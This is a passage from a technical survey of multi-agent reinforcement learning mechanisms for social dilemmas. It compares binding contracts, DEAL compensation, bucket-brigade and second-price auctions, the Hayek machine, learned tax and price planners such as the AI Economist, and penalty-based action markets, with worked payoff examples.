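Prices responded less reliably to the reward agents got for eating a fruit. The price of apples fell when the reward for eating one fell, but it didn't rise when the reward rose to as much as 40, even though the researchers expected banana farmers to bid more. These results also provide little evidence of how well agents adapt to change, because the researchers trained a new population from scratch for each condition, for about 800 million steps per agent.

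A single dependable trader could set the price. The researchers placed a marketplace in the middle of the map, where agents could exchange unlimited amounts of fruit at a fixed rate. The agents also adopted this rate in trades with each other, even when it was as extreme as three to one. The marketplace lost most of its influence only when the researchers moved it far outside the area where trees grew. Most trades then went back to about one for one.

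## Do binding contracts solve what voluntary payments leave unsolved?

Even a good price is useless if buyers are tempted to withhold payment, as they are in the action market. One remedy is to let agents make binding commitments to pay before they play. This removes the temptation, but agents can also use the commitments to manipulate each other.

### Promises made before the game

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) studies games in which players first announce, all at once, what they will pay each other for each possible combination of actions. Then they play, and a court enforces the announcements. Promises cost nothing to make, nobody can promise a negative amount, and everyone knows all the payoffs. These conditions are close to ideal for Coase's argument.

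In the main example, two players can each contribute to a public good at a cost of 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3.

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Player 1 doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing, neither gains by free-riding on a contributor, so both can contribute and get 2 each.

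But player 1 can do better with a different promise. While player 2 still promises 2, player 1 promises 1.1 for every contribution, including its own. The payoffs become:

| | Player 2 contributes | Player 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Player 1 doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 now does best by not contributing, whatever player 2 does. Player 2 then prefers to contribute, because it gets 0.1 instead of nothing. Player 1 gets 2.9 instead of 2, but the total payoff falls from 4 to 3. Paying player 2 for player 1's own contribution cancels part of the reward that player 2 had promised for it.

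Player 2 can do the same. Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as what it could secure if it alone could make promises, which is 3 for each player here. They prove that a two-player outcome without randomised choices can be an equilibrium only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. The solo payoffs add up to 6 and the best total is 4, so the efficient outcome can't be an equilibrium, and the players end up choosing their promises at random.

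The same problem arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that defects and pays the other slightly more than 1 to cooperate gets almost 4, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation. Paying the other agent this way is profitable whenever defecting gains an agent more against a cooperator than against a defector. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the two gains are equal, and agents can sustain mutual cooperation.

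Promises also work when only one player's action affects the other, as when a steel mill pollutes a laundry. They work better among three or more players because commitments are harder to cancel. A player can commit itself to an action by promising a large sum to each of the others if it does anything else. A single opponent can cancel this commitment by promising to return the sum. With two opponents, one who wants to cancel the commitment has to return both sums but receives only one. For the same reason, two players can solve their problem by leaving deposits with an outsider.

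Jackson and Wilkie expect the order of the promises to matter little, as long as each player can respond to the other's. But *Alternate contracts for side payments* concludes that efficient equilibria survive in more cases when two players take turns making promises than when they make them at the same time.

### Letting each side set the other's price

*A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (Varian, 1994) achieves efficiency by restricting what agents can announce. In its compensation mechanism, a regulator makes the payments without needing to know how much harm anyone causes.

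Suppose firm 1 produces $x$ units of output and thereby harms firm 2. Both firms first announce a price per unit. Firm 1's announcement $p_1$ sets the compensation that firm 2 receives, and firm 2's announcement $p_2$ sets the tax that firm 1 pays. Firm 1 then chooses its output. The firms end up with

$$\pi_1 = \text{profit}(x) - p_2 x - (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

$$\pi_2 = p_1 x - \text{harm}(x)$$

The squared term penalises firm 1 for announcing a different price from firm 2.

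In a made-up example, each unit sells for 12, and producing $x$ units costs firm 1 $x^2$ and causes firm 2 a loss of $x^2$. Without the mechanism, firm 1 produces 6 units and earns 36, while firm 2 loses 36. The firms' combined profit is highest at 3 units, where it is 18.

Suppose both firms announce a price of 8. Firm 1 produces 2 units, and a small increase in output would harm firm 2 by only 4 per unit. Since firm 2 receives 8 per unit, it wants more output, so it lowers the tax. Firm 1 lowers its announced price to match and avoid the penalty. If both announce 4, firm 1 produces 4 units, and a small increase would harm firm 2 by 8 per unit, more than the 4 it receives, so firm 2 raises the tax. They settle at 6, where firm 1 produces 3 units and each firm ends up with 9.

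This argument requires both firms to know each other's costs and to foresee how output responds to the tax. Simple per-unit prices also work only if costs and harms are convex, meaning that each extra unit adds at least as much as the one before. Varian describes a version that requires less knowledge, in which firm 1 copies the last price firm 2 announced and firm 2 adjusts its price in small steps. This version reaches the same outcome if it starts close enough to it.

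However, the mechanism isn't voluntary. Firm 1 earned 36 when it could pollute freely but gets only 9 under the mechanism, so it would refuse to join if it could. The firms also must not make side promises, which Jackson and Wilkie warn can undo an otherwise efficient mechanism.

### One contract that everyone has to accept

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, designed contracts for learning agents. One agent proposes a contract before the game starts, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract makes budget-balanced transfers of reward between agents throughout the game, depending on the state and on what everyone does.

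A contract changes only the agents' rewards. They can still choose any action, so no action can breach the contract. Because the agents agreed to it, the contract can also impose fines, which the promises in Jackson and Wilkie's game could not.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, agent 1 could propose that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays that cooperator 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

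| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now dominant for both agents. If agent 2 rejects the contract, both will defect and get 1, so it accepts and gets 3. Unilateral promises fail in this game, but the contract succeeds because it is a single package that neither agent can alter with a promise of its own. Jackson and Wilkie had themselves suggested that agreements ruling out further contracts would help.

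Contracts can also deal with free-riding among buyers. In Cleanup, when an agent removes a piece of waste, a contract can split the cost among all the other agents, and it takes effect only if they all sign.

### When is the result efficient?

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that with such contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total return. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing only its own strategy at any point, including points the agents never reach. This requirement rules out empty threats, such as an agent threatening not to clean even under a contract that makes cleaning worthwhile.

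The theorem has several assumptions:

- Every agent sees the full state, rewards are bounded, and later rewards count for less.
- Only one agent ever makes proposals.
- A contract can set a different transfer for every state and combination of actions, up to a generous limit, and can include a payment on signing.
- The environment enforces an accepted contract until the game ends.
- Agents play perfectly from every point onwards, so they have to know what the game is worth to them with and without each contract.

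For the proof, let $W^*$ be the highest possible total return and $V_j$ what agent $j$ would get without a contract. Agent $j$ rejects any contract that gives it less than $V_j$. The proposer, agent $i$, can therefore get at most

$$W^* - \sum_{j \ne i} V_j$$

The proposer can reach this limit by proposing the plan that produces $W^*$, with a fine that makes any departure unprofitable. Signing payments then leave every other agent with exactly $V_j$.

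In equilibrium, those agents accept the exact offer even though they gain nothing by accepting. If they refused it, the proposer could offer each of them a tiny amount more, which they would accept, but it would always prefer to offer a still tinier amount and so would have no best choice. The accepted contract must also produce $W^*$, because with a smaller total, the proposer could reach its limit only if someone got less than $V_j$.

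(The fine in the published proof equals the largest return an agent could earn in the whole game. That can be too small if the plan gives an agent a negative return, because by departing from it the agent also avoids a loss. Doubling the fine, and raising the limit on transfers to match, closes this gap.)

### Learning which contracts to sign

Learning agents don't know in advance what a contract is worth. If they learn to play and to negotiate at the same time, a good contract may look bad at first because the agents haven't yet learned to play well under it. The proposer may then settle on a worse one.

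Christoffersen and colleagues train agents to play under contracts and to negotiate them in separate stages, using a method called MOCA (multi-objective contract augmentation learning). For the first 90% of training, MOCA imposes random contracts, and the agents learn how to play under each. It then freezes their play and trains them only to propose, accept and reject contracts. The second stage counts the votes of only two randomly drawn agents besides the proposer, so with eight agents the training doesn't require unanimous consent.

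The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight PPO agents in five games, with five runs per setting. They wrote the form of each contract by hand and let the agents choose only the size of the transfer. For comparison, they trained agents separately on their own rewards, let agents make gifts, and trained one central controller to choose everyone's actions.

| Game | What the contract does | Result with contracts |
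|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defectors pay the other agents | Best possible total for all group sizes |
| Public Goods | Agents pay the others for what they don't invest | Far above separate training, but MOCA did worse than ordinary training with contracts in larger groups |
| Harvest | Agents pay the others for taking an apple with few apples nearby | MOCA at least matched the central controller with four and eight agents |
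| Cleanup | The others share the payment for each piece of waste removed | MOCA at least matched the central controller; ordinary training with contracts fell behind with four and eight agents |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead pay the ambulance | About equal to the central controller and well above separate training |

In two-agent Harvest, agents trained separately did best. The map was large enough that they hardly interfered with each other, so a contract had little to solve.

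Agents that match or beat the central controller may still be far from the best possible total, because the controller itself can learn badly. It has to choose among all combinations of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Christoffersen and colleagues also wrote much of the solution into the contracts. In Harvest, for example, they decided that taking an apple is harmful if fewer than four others grow within a distance of 5, so the agents only had to find a suitable price for doing it. They acknowledge that hand-written contracts won't scale to games where the source of the harm is less obvious, and suggest learning which features of the state a contract should use.

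### Contracts that fix the actions themselves

Christoffersen and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2020 design by Edward Hughes and colleagues, in which agents commit to particular actions but don't pay each other. Such commitments would solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, since both agents gain from committing to cooperate. But no agent would agree to clean the river while others eat the apples. In Emergency Merge, a car loses 1 and the ambulance loses 100 for each step they spend on the road, but without payment the cars have no reason to give way. The designer would also have to program complex behaviour such as cleaning before an agent could commit to it.

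One method combines fixed actions with compensation. Linhoff-Popien, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Emergent Agreements with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were concerned with agents that can't make credible promises or threats. Schmid's thesis describes a method called DEAL (distributed emergent agreement learning) that addresses this problem by having one agent give way and the other compensate it:

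1. The agents first train without contracts, and the system saves each agent's Q-values.
2. They then train again with additional choices. At each step, an agent can offer a contract to a particular agent, accept any offers made to it, or do neither.
3. When an offer meets an acceptance, the environment chooses both agents' actions. The agent that made the offer takes its best action according to its saved Q-values, and the agent that accepted takes its worst.
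4. For each step, the first agent owes the second the difference between the second agent's highest and lowest Q-value:

$$c = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A payment made $n$ steps later grows to $c/\gamma^n$, so that waiting costs the recipient nothing.

Suppose two agents in a factory want the same machine. Agent 1's job is worth 5, but only if it finishes first, and agent 2's is worth 1 whenever it finishes. Agent 2's saved values for its four possible moves are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. Under a one-step contract, agent 2 retreats, which is the move worth 0.6, and is owed the 0.3 it gives up by not making its best move. With a discount factor of 0.95, this debt grows to 0.35 if agent 1 pays three steps later. If the retreat raises agent 1's chance of finishing first from 50% to 100%, agent 1 gains 2.5 in expected reward at a cost of 0.3.

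An agent's worst move often takes the agent away from a machine it needs, which clears the way for its rival. Schmid also tried moves with the second-, third- and fourth-lowest values, and random moves. The worst move gave the highest average reward, and random moves gave the lowest.

### DEAL in the simulated factory

Schmid first tested DEAL with two agents on a five-by-five grid with three machines. Each agent had to visit machines to complete a job and lost reward at every step until it finished. A machine became unavailable for 6 to 12 steps after use. Over 100 test episodes per setting, agents with DEAL had a higher average total reward than agents without it, however long machines stayed unavailable.

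He then varied how urgent the jobs were. An agent with an urgent job always lost 0.5 per step, while an agent with a less urgent one lost between 0.01 and 0.5. DEAL did better in five of the six settings, and agents made more contracts as the difference in urgency grew, as one would expect if they were trading sensibly.

But DEAL also did better when both jobs were equally urgent, where trade should help least. Schmid suspects that the agents benefited from reusing behaviour they had already learned. DEAL trains its agents twice, which takes twice as much computation as independent training. A fairer comparison would give agents without contracts the same amount of training.

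Would an agent choose to use contracts at all? Schmid took agents that had finished training, with or without DEAL, and played every pairing for 250 episodes. The average rewards were:

| | Agent 2 uses DEAL | Agent 2 doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses DEAL** | −3.0, −3.3 | −6.8, −4.5 |
| **Agent 1 doesn't** | −4.3, −5.9 | −5.1, −3.9 |

Both agents do best if both use contracts, and neither would then gain by switching. But if neither uses them, an agent that switched alone would do worse. Agent 1 should use DEAL only if it thinks agent 2 is more than 57% likely to use it, and for agent 2 the threshold is 63%. Contracts therefore solve one cooperation problem but leave the problem of getting everyone to adopt them.

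This second problem may be smaller than the table suggests. An agent trained with DEAL has probably learned to rely on its rival giving way, and in Schmid's test it could not adjust when the rival didn't give way. If the agent could keep learning, it might recover most of the loss.

The larger tests had four machines and 4, 8 or 16 agents. In each episode, one agent had a job worth 5 if it finished before everyone else, and the others had jobs worth 1. Schmid ran each method 30 times. PPO agents with DEAL earned the highest total at all three group sizes, although PPO had gained nothing from an action market in a similar factory. Deep Q-learners with DEAL came second, and agents without contracts earned much less than both. MADDPG, a method that trains agents centrally, had the lowest total, and its performance declined during training.

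Schmid also mixed trained agents with and without DEAL in groups of 16. Individual rewards mostly rose with the number of agents using contracts, though a few agents did better in some mixed groups.

### Who keeps the gain?

In Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, the proposer takes the entire gain from cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, agent 1 can propose a contract that requires agent 2 to pay agent 1 2 units on signing. Both agents then cooperate, but agent 1 ends up with 5 and agent 2 with 1, which is what agent 2 would get from mutual defection.

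A designer can cap transfers to make the division fairer, but Christoffersen and colleagues warn that this may reduce the total. They show that letting agents take turns as proposer can also lead to an inefficient outcome. What an agent can demand depends on what it would get if it rejected the contract, so an early proposer can use its contract to steer the game towards states that strengthen its position later.

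The experiments don't show how learning agents would divide the gain, because the contracts included no signing payments. An agent with imprecise estimates might well reject a contract that left it no better off, so a proposer would probably have to share some of the gain.

DEAL favours the agent that makes the offer in the same way. In the factory example, agent 2 receives just enough to cover its loss of 0.3, while agent 1 keeps the remaining 2.2. Agent 2 can end up worse off, because unpaid compensation lapses at the end of an episode, as debts do in Schmid's other markets.

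### What if actions are hidden?

A contract that fines agents for departing from the plan has to identify which agent departed. Christoffersen and colleagues show that if the next state always reveals whether an agent departed and which one, the contract can depend on only the current and next states, not on the agents' actions. This also makes the contract much simpler to write down.

Often the state doesn't show which agent was at fault. Suppose a river is dirtier than planned, and any of the agents could have failed to clean it. Fining all of them would give each a reason to clean, but a budget-balanced contract can't do that, because any money one agent loses must go to another. The contract must either give up budget balance and send the fines outside the group, or pay some agents that may have been at fault.

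### What if the values are wrong?

DEAL can be used without knowing why an agent's action reduces reward, but it relies on Q-values that agents learned before contracts existed. Once agents start giving way to each other, these values may no longer be accurate.

Random errors also bias the compensation upwards. Suppose all four of agent 2's moves are worth 0.8, but each estimate can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates could then be as large as 0.2, and agent 1 would compensate agent 2 even though agent 2 gave up nothing.

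An owner could also inflate the values deliberately. Multiplying all of agent 2's Q-values by eight leaves its best and worst moves unchanged, but raises its compensation from 0.3 to 2.4. Agent 1 would still have reason to offer the contract, because it would still gain slightly from it.

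## Can auctions or taxes do the work of bilateral trade?

Payments, shares and contracts require particular agents to reach an agreement. Auctions and taxes can instead set transfers by a common rule. An auction calculates payments from everyone's bids. In a tax system, a planner decides who pays and who receives, so nobody has to find a trading partner.

### Passing credit back along a chain

Researchers first used auctions in machine learning to solve a different problem, which was how to reward many small programs that contribute to one result. If three programs finish a task in three steps and the environment rewards only the last program, the first two get nothing, even though their work was necessary.

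John Holland's bucket brigade, from 1985, lets agents sell their work to one another. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a series of auctions in which agents bid for the right to act on the current state, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner. Each winner in effect buys the state from the previous winner, changes it, and sells it to the next.

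In a made-up example, agents A, B and C win three auctions in a row with bids of 1, 2 and 4, and the finished task is worth 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to the system | 2 from B | 1 |
| B | 2 to A | 4 from C | 2 |
| C | 4 to B | 10 from the environment | 6 |

A rival that can also do the last step could outbid C by offering 5 and still make 5, so competition pushes the last bid up towards 10. Once it reaches 9, B's work sells for 9 instead of 4. Agents competing for the middle step can then afford to bid more, which raises the price of A's work too. If the bids settle, each is close to the reward that eventually follows, much like a Q-value. An agent that spoils the task loses money, because it has paid for the situation and nobody wants to buy the result.

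### The Hayek machine

Holland's systems never linked many programs into chains that solved interesting problems. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, attribute this to unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and shared any reward, so a rule could profit by being active at the right moment, even if its action did harm.

The Hayek machine, which Baum (1999) presented in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, avoids this by auctioning the whole world to one program at a time. Only the owner can act on the world, collect its reward or sell it. An owner that doesn't want to sell can outbid everyone else at no cost, because it pays itself.

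The programs start as random code. In Baum and Durdanovic's version, a program with more than ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself, gives the copy the starting capital, and takes about a tenth of its profits. A program disappears when its wealth falls below its starting capital. Every payment one program makes goes to another, so if all the others make only profitable trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the environment pays out.

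In Blocks World, the system had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between three other stacks, and it got a reward only for a complete copy. It learned to solve almost all random problems with stacks 200 blocks high. A neural network trained on an easier version managed stacks of four blocks, or eight when given a hand-coded count of the blocks already in place.

Baum and Durdanovic also broke the rules on purpose:

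- When programs could create money, they learned to do that instead of solving the problems.
- When money drained away too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random programs.
- When the highest bidder won only with a probability proportional to its bid, so that owners could no longer refuse to sell, the system never got past six blocks.

These tests give firmer support to Schmid's observation that learning is more stable when agents can't generate reward, though in a very different system.

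### Why truthful bids can be best

In the bucket brigade, winners pay what they bid, so each has a reason to bid less than the right to act is worth. A second-price (Vickrey) auction removes this reason because the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

Suppose the right to act is worth 5 to an agent, and the winner pays the best rival bid. If that bid is 3, the agent wins with any bid above 3, pays 3 and gains 2. If it is 7, the agent can win only by paying 7, which would lose it 2. A bid of 5 wins exactly when winning is profitable, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy and agents don't have to guess what others will bid.

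Chang and colleagues built a chain of such auctions. If an agent wins at step $t$ and the environment then pays $r_t$, its profit is

$$r_t + \gamma\, b^{\text{first}}_{t+1} - b^{\text{second}}_t$$

where $b^{\text{first}}_{t+1}$ is the highest bid at the next step and $b^{\text{second}}_t$ is the second-highest bid at this one. They prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for every agent to bid the true Q-value of its action, and that the group then always takes the best action available.

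The result is weaker than dominance because the value of acting now depends on what later agents will bid. There can also be bad equilibria. Suppose the right to act is worth 1 to one agent and 2 to another, and the first bids 100 while the second bids 0. The first agent wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to win, so neither gains by changing only its own bid.

The formula also violates budget balance. If the top bids are 8 and 5, the buyer pays 5 but the seller receives 8. Buyers can then bid far above what the right is worth at no extra cost, which inflates the value of every earlier step. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble. Their remedy is to include at least two copies of every agent, so that the two highest bids are the same in equilibrium. (Each winner then pays exactly what the right is worth and makes no profit.)

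They tested this in a row of states where the only reward, 0.8, came from reaching the far end. Groups without copies failed to find the best policy. The groups that learned fastest had copies and used the second-highest bid as both the price the buyer paid and the amount the seller received. In a two-room task, a group of this kind also adapted faster than a single learner when the rewarded goal changed.

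### One shared task or conflicting goals?

All these systems divide a single task among agents. The agents earn income only from the auctions, and it doesn't matter if they make no profit. In a social dilemma, by contrast, each agent has its own reward, several agents act at once, and an action can harm agents that have no part in the sale.

An auction could still settle some dilemmas. If the environment auctioned the right to take each coin in the Coin Game, the coin's owner would bid up to 3 and each rival up to 1, so the owner would win and pay 1, however many rivals there were, whereas paying three rivals to step back at Schmid's price would cost 3.75. But the environment would have to stop the losers from taking the coin, which requires more power than moving reward between agents.

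Auctions do worse when the harm is spread out. Suppose eating the last apple in a patch gives one agent a reward of 1 and lowers the rewards of nine others by 0.5 each. The total harm is 4.5, but no victim would bid more than 0.5 to save the patch, so the agent that wants the apple gets it.

### Auctions among language models

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent is a pair of prompts, one for deciding when to act and one for acting, and all agents use the same model. The highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner. Agents also pay rent, and the system replaces those whose wealth falls below zero.

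In this system, an agent's bid never changes. Each newcomer is given a bid slightly above its highest competitor's, which guarantees it one chance to act. The bid therefore doesn't estimate what acting is worth, and overbidding is corrected when an agent pays more than it earns and goes bankrupt.

On a set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% correct in the best run, but the average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scores working alone. The result on financial research is stronger. Agents with one tool each reached 60%, compared with 45% for a single agent with all four tools and 50% for a group that debated. Qi and colleagues found that results on this task got worse without the auctions, and that an added agent with every tool didn't take over the population.

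Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call all such systems deep markets, because one state passes from owner to owner. They propose wide markets, which split the world into separate goods. Many agents could then act at once, and each would need to value only the goods it uses, such as iron ore. They also show that a market can reproduce the computation of a simple neural network, though not how it learns.

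The proposal includes no experiments, and it assumes a procedure for finding prices at which supply equals demand, which is often computationally intractable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also admit that blindly trying out large numbers of simple agents is inefficient compared with ordinary neural network training. A further problem for social dilemmas is that an agent in a wide market can, by definition, change only the goods it owns. This rules out external costs, such as a firm polluting someone else's river, instead of putting a price on them.

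### A planner that learns the incentives

A planner can deal with external costs directly by rewarding or punishing the actions that cause them. Current research usually treats this as a leader-follower problem. In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, a leader chooses incentives so that the followers' best response serves the leader's objective.

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had a planner learn such incentives for two agents. The planner observes the agents' actions and can raise or lower each one's reward by up to 3. Its objective is the sum of their rewards before these payments, so the payments affect it only by changing what the agents learn. The planner therefore adjusts its payments according to their effect after the agents' next learning update. Givers in LIO also look one update ahead, but they adjust their payments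 to raise their own return rather than the agents' total.

In all three test games, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector and the cooperator get 4 and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 3.5 and 2 in Chicken, and 2 and 0 in the Stag Hunt. The table shows the probability of mutual cooperation after 4,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
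|---|---|---|---|
| No planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 rounds after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner can only move reward between agents | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner has to estimate values from play | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

Cooperation continued without the planner only in the Stag Hunt, where it is already an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner had to stay, but its payments fell towards zero. It first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once defection had become rare.

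In the Stag Hunt, redistribution could make cooperation dominant by requiring a lone defector to give its victim slightly more than 1. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution did badly because it can't make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so, but it doesn't need to do either. The average of 69.2% has a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which is what seven runs at about 99% and three near zero would produce. The planner probably found a good rule in most runs and failed to learn one in the others.

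The planner also produced cooperation in a ten-agent Prisoner's Dilemma. But all these games are tiny, and in the successful runs the planner had exact information about how the agents' policies would change.

### Learned taxes

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, trained a planner to set income taxes. Four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some earn more per house than others, and each wants income but dislikes work. At the start of each of ten tax years, the planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket. It can see trades but not agents' skills. The tax revenue goes back to all agents in equal parts, so an agent with income $z_i$ that owes tax $T(z_i)$ ends up with

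$$z_i - T(z_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} T(z_j)$$

During training, the agents learn how to work and trade under the current taxes while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best results. This is unstable because each side keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues therefore phased in the disutility of labour and then the taxes. The agents first trained under random tax rates, and the planner started optimising only once they could respond sensibly to many different rates.

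As a check, they used a one-step economy with 100 agents, for which the economist Emmanuel Saez had worked out the best tax formula. The planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the building game, it did better than Saez's formula on both measures of success:

| Gain over the Saez tax | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility, weighted towards agents with low incomes | 8% | 2% |
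| Equality multiplied by productivity | 12% | 8.6% |

The formula assumes that agents don't affect each other's incomes, but in the game they do. When the tax on high incomes rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, so the agents that gathered them earned less, although their own tax rates hadn't changed.

A flat income tax with equal redistribution is mathematically the same as holding shares. At tax rate $t$, every agent receives a fraction $t/N$ of every other agent's income. For two agents, the 40% share that resolves the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0 corresponds to an 80% tax. Where work takes effort, a rate that high would also discourage useful work. Taxing only the harmful action would avoid this, but the planner would have to know which action is harmful and how much harm it does.

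### Learned prices for a fishery

A planner can also target harm through prices. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) simulates eight harvesters that catch four kinds of fish, where overfishing reduces everyone's future catch. Each harvester learns to choose how much effort to put into each kind based on its previous effort and income and the previous prices. At the same time, a planner learns to set prices based on the stocks, everyone's effort, and the buyers' budgets and valuations. The planner's reward combines harvesters' income, buyers' satisfaction, fairness and the size of the stocks.

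Danassis and colleagues compared its prices with market prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish are sold. They ran each simulation eight times.

| | Market prices | Planner, four equal goals | Planner, stocks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock below its natural level | 34% | 28.5% | 26% |
| The same, when fish are scarce | 97.3% | 82.1% | 63.3% |
| Episodes in which a stock ran out, when fish are scarce | 9.8% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

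With four equal goals and normal stocks, harvesters and buyers were each about 7% worse off than under market prices. The planner's prices differed from the market's by 170% to 437% on average, depending on the fish. When Danassis and colleagues penalised the planner for such differences, the gap shrank to between 17% and 20%, which they see as a more realistic intervention. But stocks were then 33.6% below their natural level, almost the same as with no planner.

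### The case for a planner and the case for trade

A planner has the biggest advantage when an action helps many agents a little. Suppose an agent in Cleanup gives up 2 by cleaning the river, and each of four others gains 1. None of the four would pay 2 for a gain of 1. A planner can take 0.6 from each and give the cleaner 2.4, so that all five gain 0.4. A contract could do the same only if all five signed it.

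To do this, the planner has to know roughly how much an agent loses by cleaning and how much the others gain. Bilateral trade needs less central knowledge, since each agent can judge its own gains and losses. In second-price auctions, agents reveal this private knowledge through their bids. Planners have to infer it, and Baumann and colleagues' results in the Prisoner's Dilemma show how much can go wrong when they rely on estimates. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) addresses this with a planner that learns to infer agents' hidden traits.

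Agents also have reasons to mislead a planner. In the AI Economist, high earners learned to lower their total tax by concentrating their income in some years. The learned taxes still did better than the alternatives. Agents that report their own preferences can lie more directly. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a planner that commits to a rule in advance and predicts which false report would benefit each type of agent. A second-price auction protects against lies by a single bidder, but not against collusion. If three bidders value an item at 8, 7 and 2, the first can bribe the second to stay out, which lowers the price from 7 to 2.

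Another advantage of trade is that agents can refuse it. The best builder in the AI Economist could not refuse the taxes it paid for the others. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (2025) trains its planner to make agents more willing to take part, while also increasing total welfare and reducing the gains from lying.

Budget balance doesn't clearly favour either side. The AI Economist returns all the tax it collects, and Baum and Durdanovic's programs pass money on to each other. Baumann and colleagues' unrestricted planner adds and removes reward, by about 0.77 per round on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A government might have to pay subsidies to put the fishery's prices into practice.

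Finally, someone has to choose what the planner maximises. When the fishery's planner maximised only buyers' welfare, that welfare rose by 15% and the harvesters' fell by 73%. In the AI Economist, a tax modelled on the US federal system always did worse than the Saez tax on one measure but often did better on the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such rankings also depend on the simulation including every way agents can respond, which in reality might include hiding income or moving abroad.

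Outsiders may not know what rule a planner is using. *DIML* (2026) proposes a way to reconstruct the rule from how agents behave as they learn, so that auditors could check it. Bilateral trade needs no official goal, but it isn't neutral, because the outcome depends on who initially had the right to act and who can afford to pay.

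## Why can penalties work where payments fail?

Planners can fine agents as well as pay them, and agents can do the same to each other. A negative price in the action market turns an offer into a threat, because one agent names an action and the other pays a fine if it takes that action. When Schmid and colleagues added this market to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, only a negative price increased cooperation. At a price of −1.9, their Q-learners consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps.

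When prices are positive, a buyer can save money by withdrawing its offer if its partner is going to cooperate anyway, as in the Coin Game. An agent that threatens to fine defection pays nothing while its partner cooperates, so it saves nothing by withdrawing the threat.

### Who can fine whom, and for what?

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021), each agent chooses its own move at every step and also names a move to fine, which can be cooperation, defection or neither. If the other agent makes the named move, it pays a fine $F$ to the agent that named it. The rewards therefore follow the action market's formula with a price of $-F$. Threatening a fine is free, whether the named move is cooperation or defection. Each agent can fine only one other agent per step. In larger groups, the environment pairs the agents at random and draws new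 pairs every time.

Schmid and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners on a Prisoner's Dilemma in 100 runs of 4,000 steps each. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its victim gets −0.5. Without fines, some pairs ended in mutual defection. With a fine of 2, the pairs reached full cooperation. In Chicken, fines brought agents close to the best possible total payoff. In the Stag Hunt, agents came close to it even without fines.

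In tests of prices from −5 to 10, a price of −2 gave the best results in all three games. Some positive prices also increased cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although they made learning less stable. Schmid later tested 150 prices in the same range. Fines of at least 1.8 almost always led to full cooperation, and smaller fines did much worse.

### Fining cooperation also pays

Suppose an agent's partner fines cooperation with probability $q_C$ and defection with probability $q_D$. By cooperating, the agent gives up 0.5, and its expected fine changes from $F q_D$ to $F q_C$. Cooperation therefore pays when

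$$F\,(q_D - q_C) > 0.5$$

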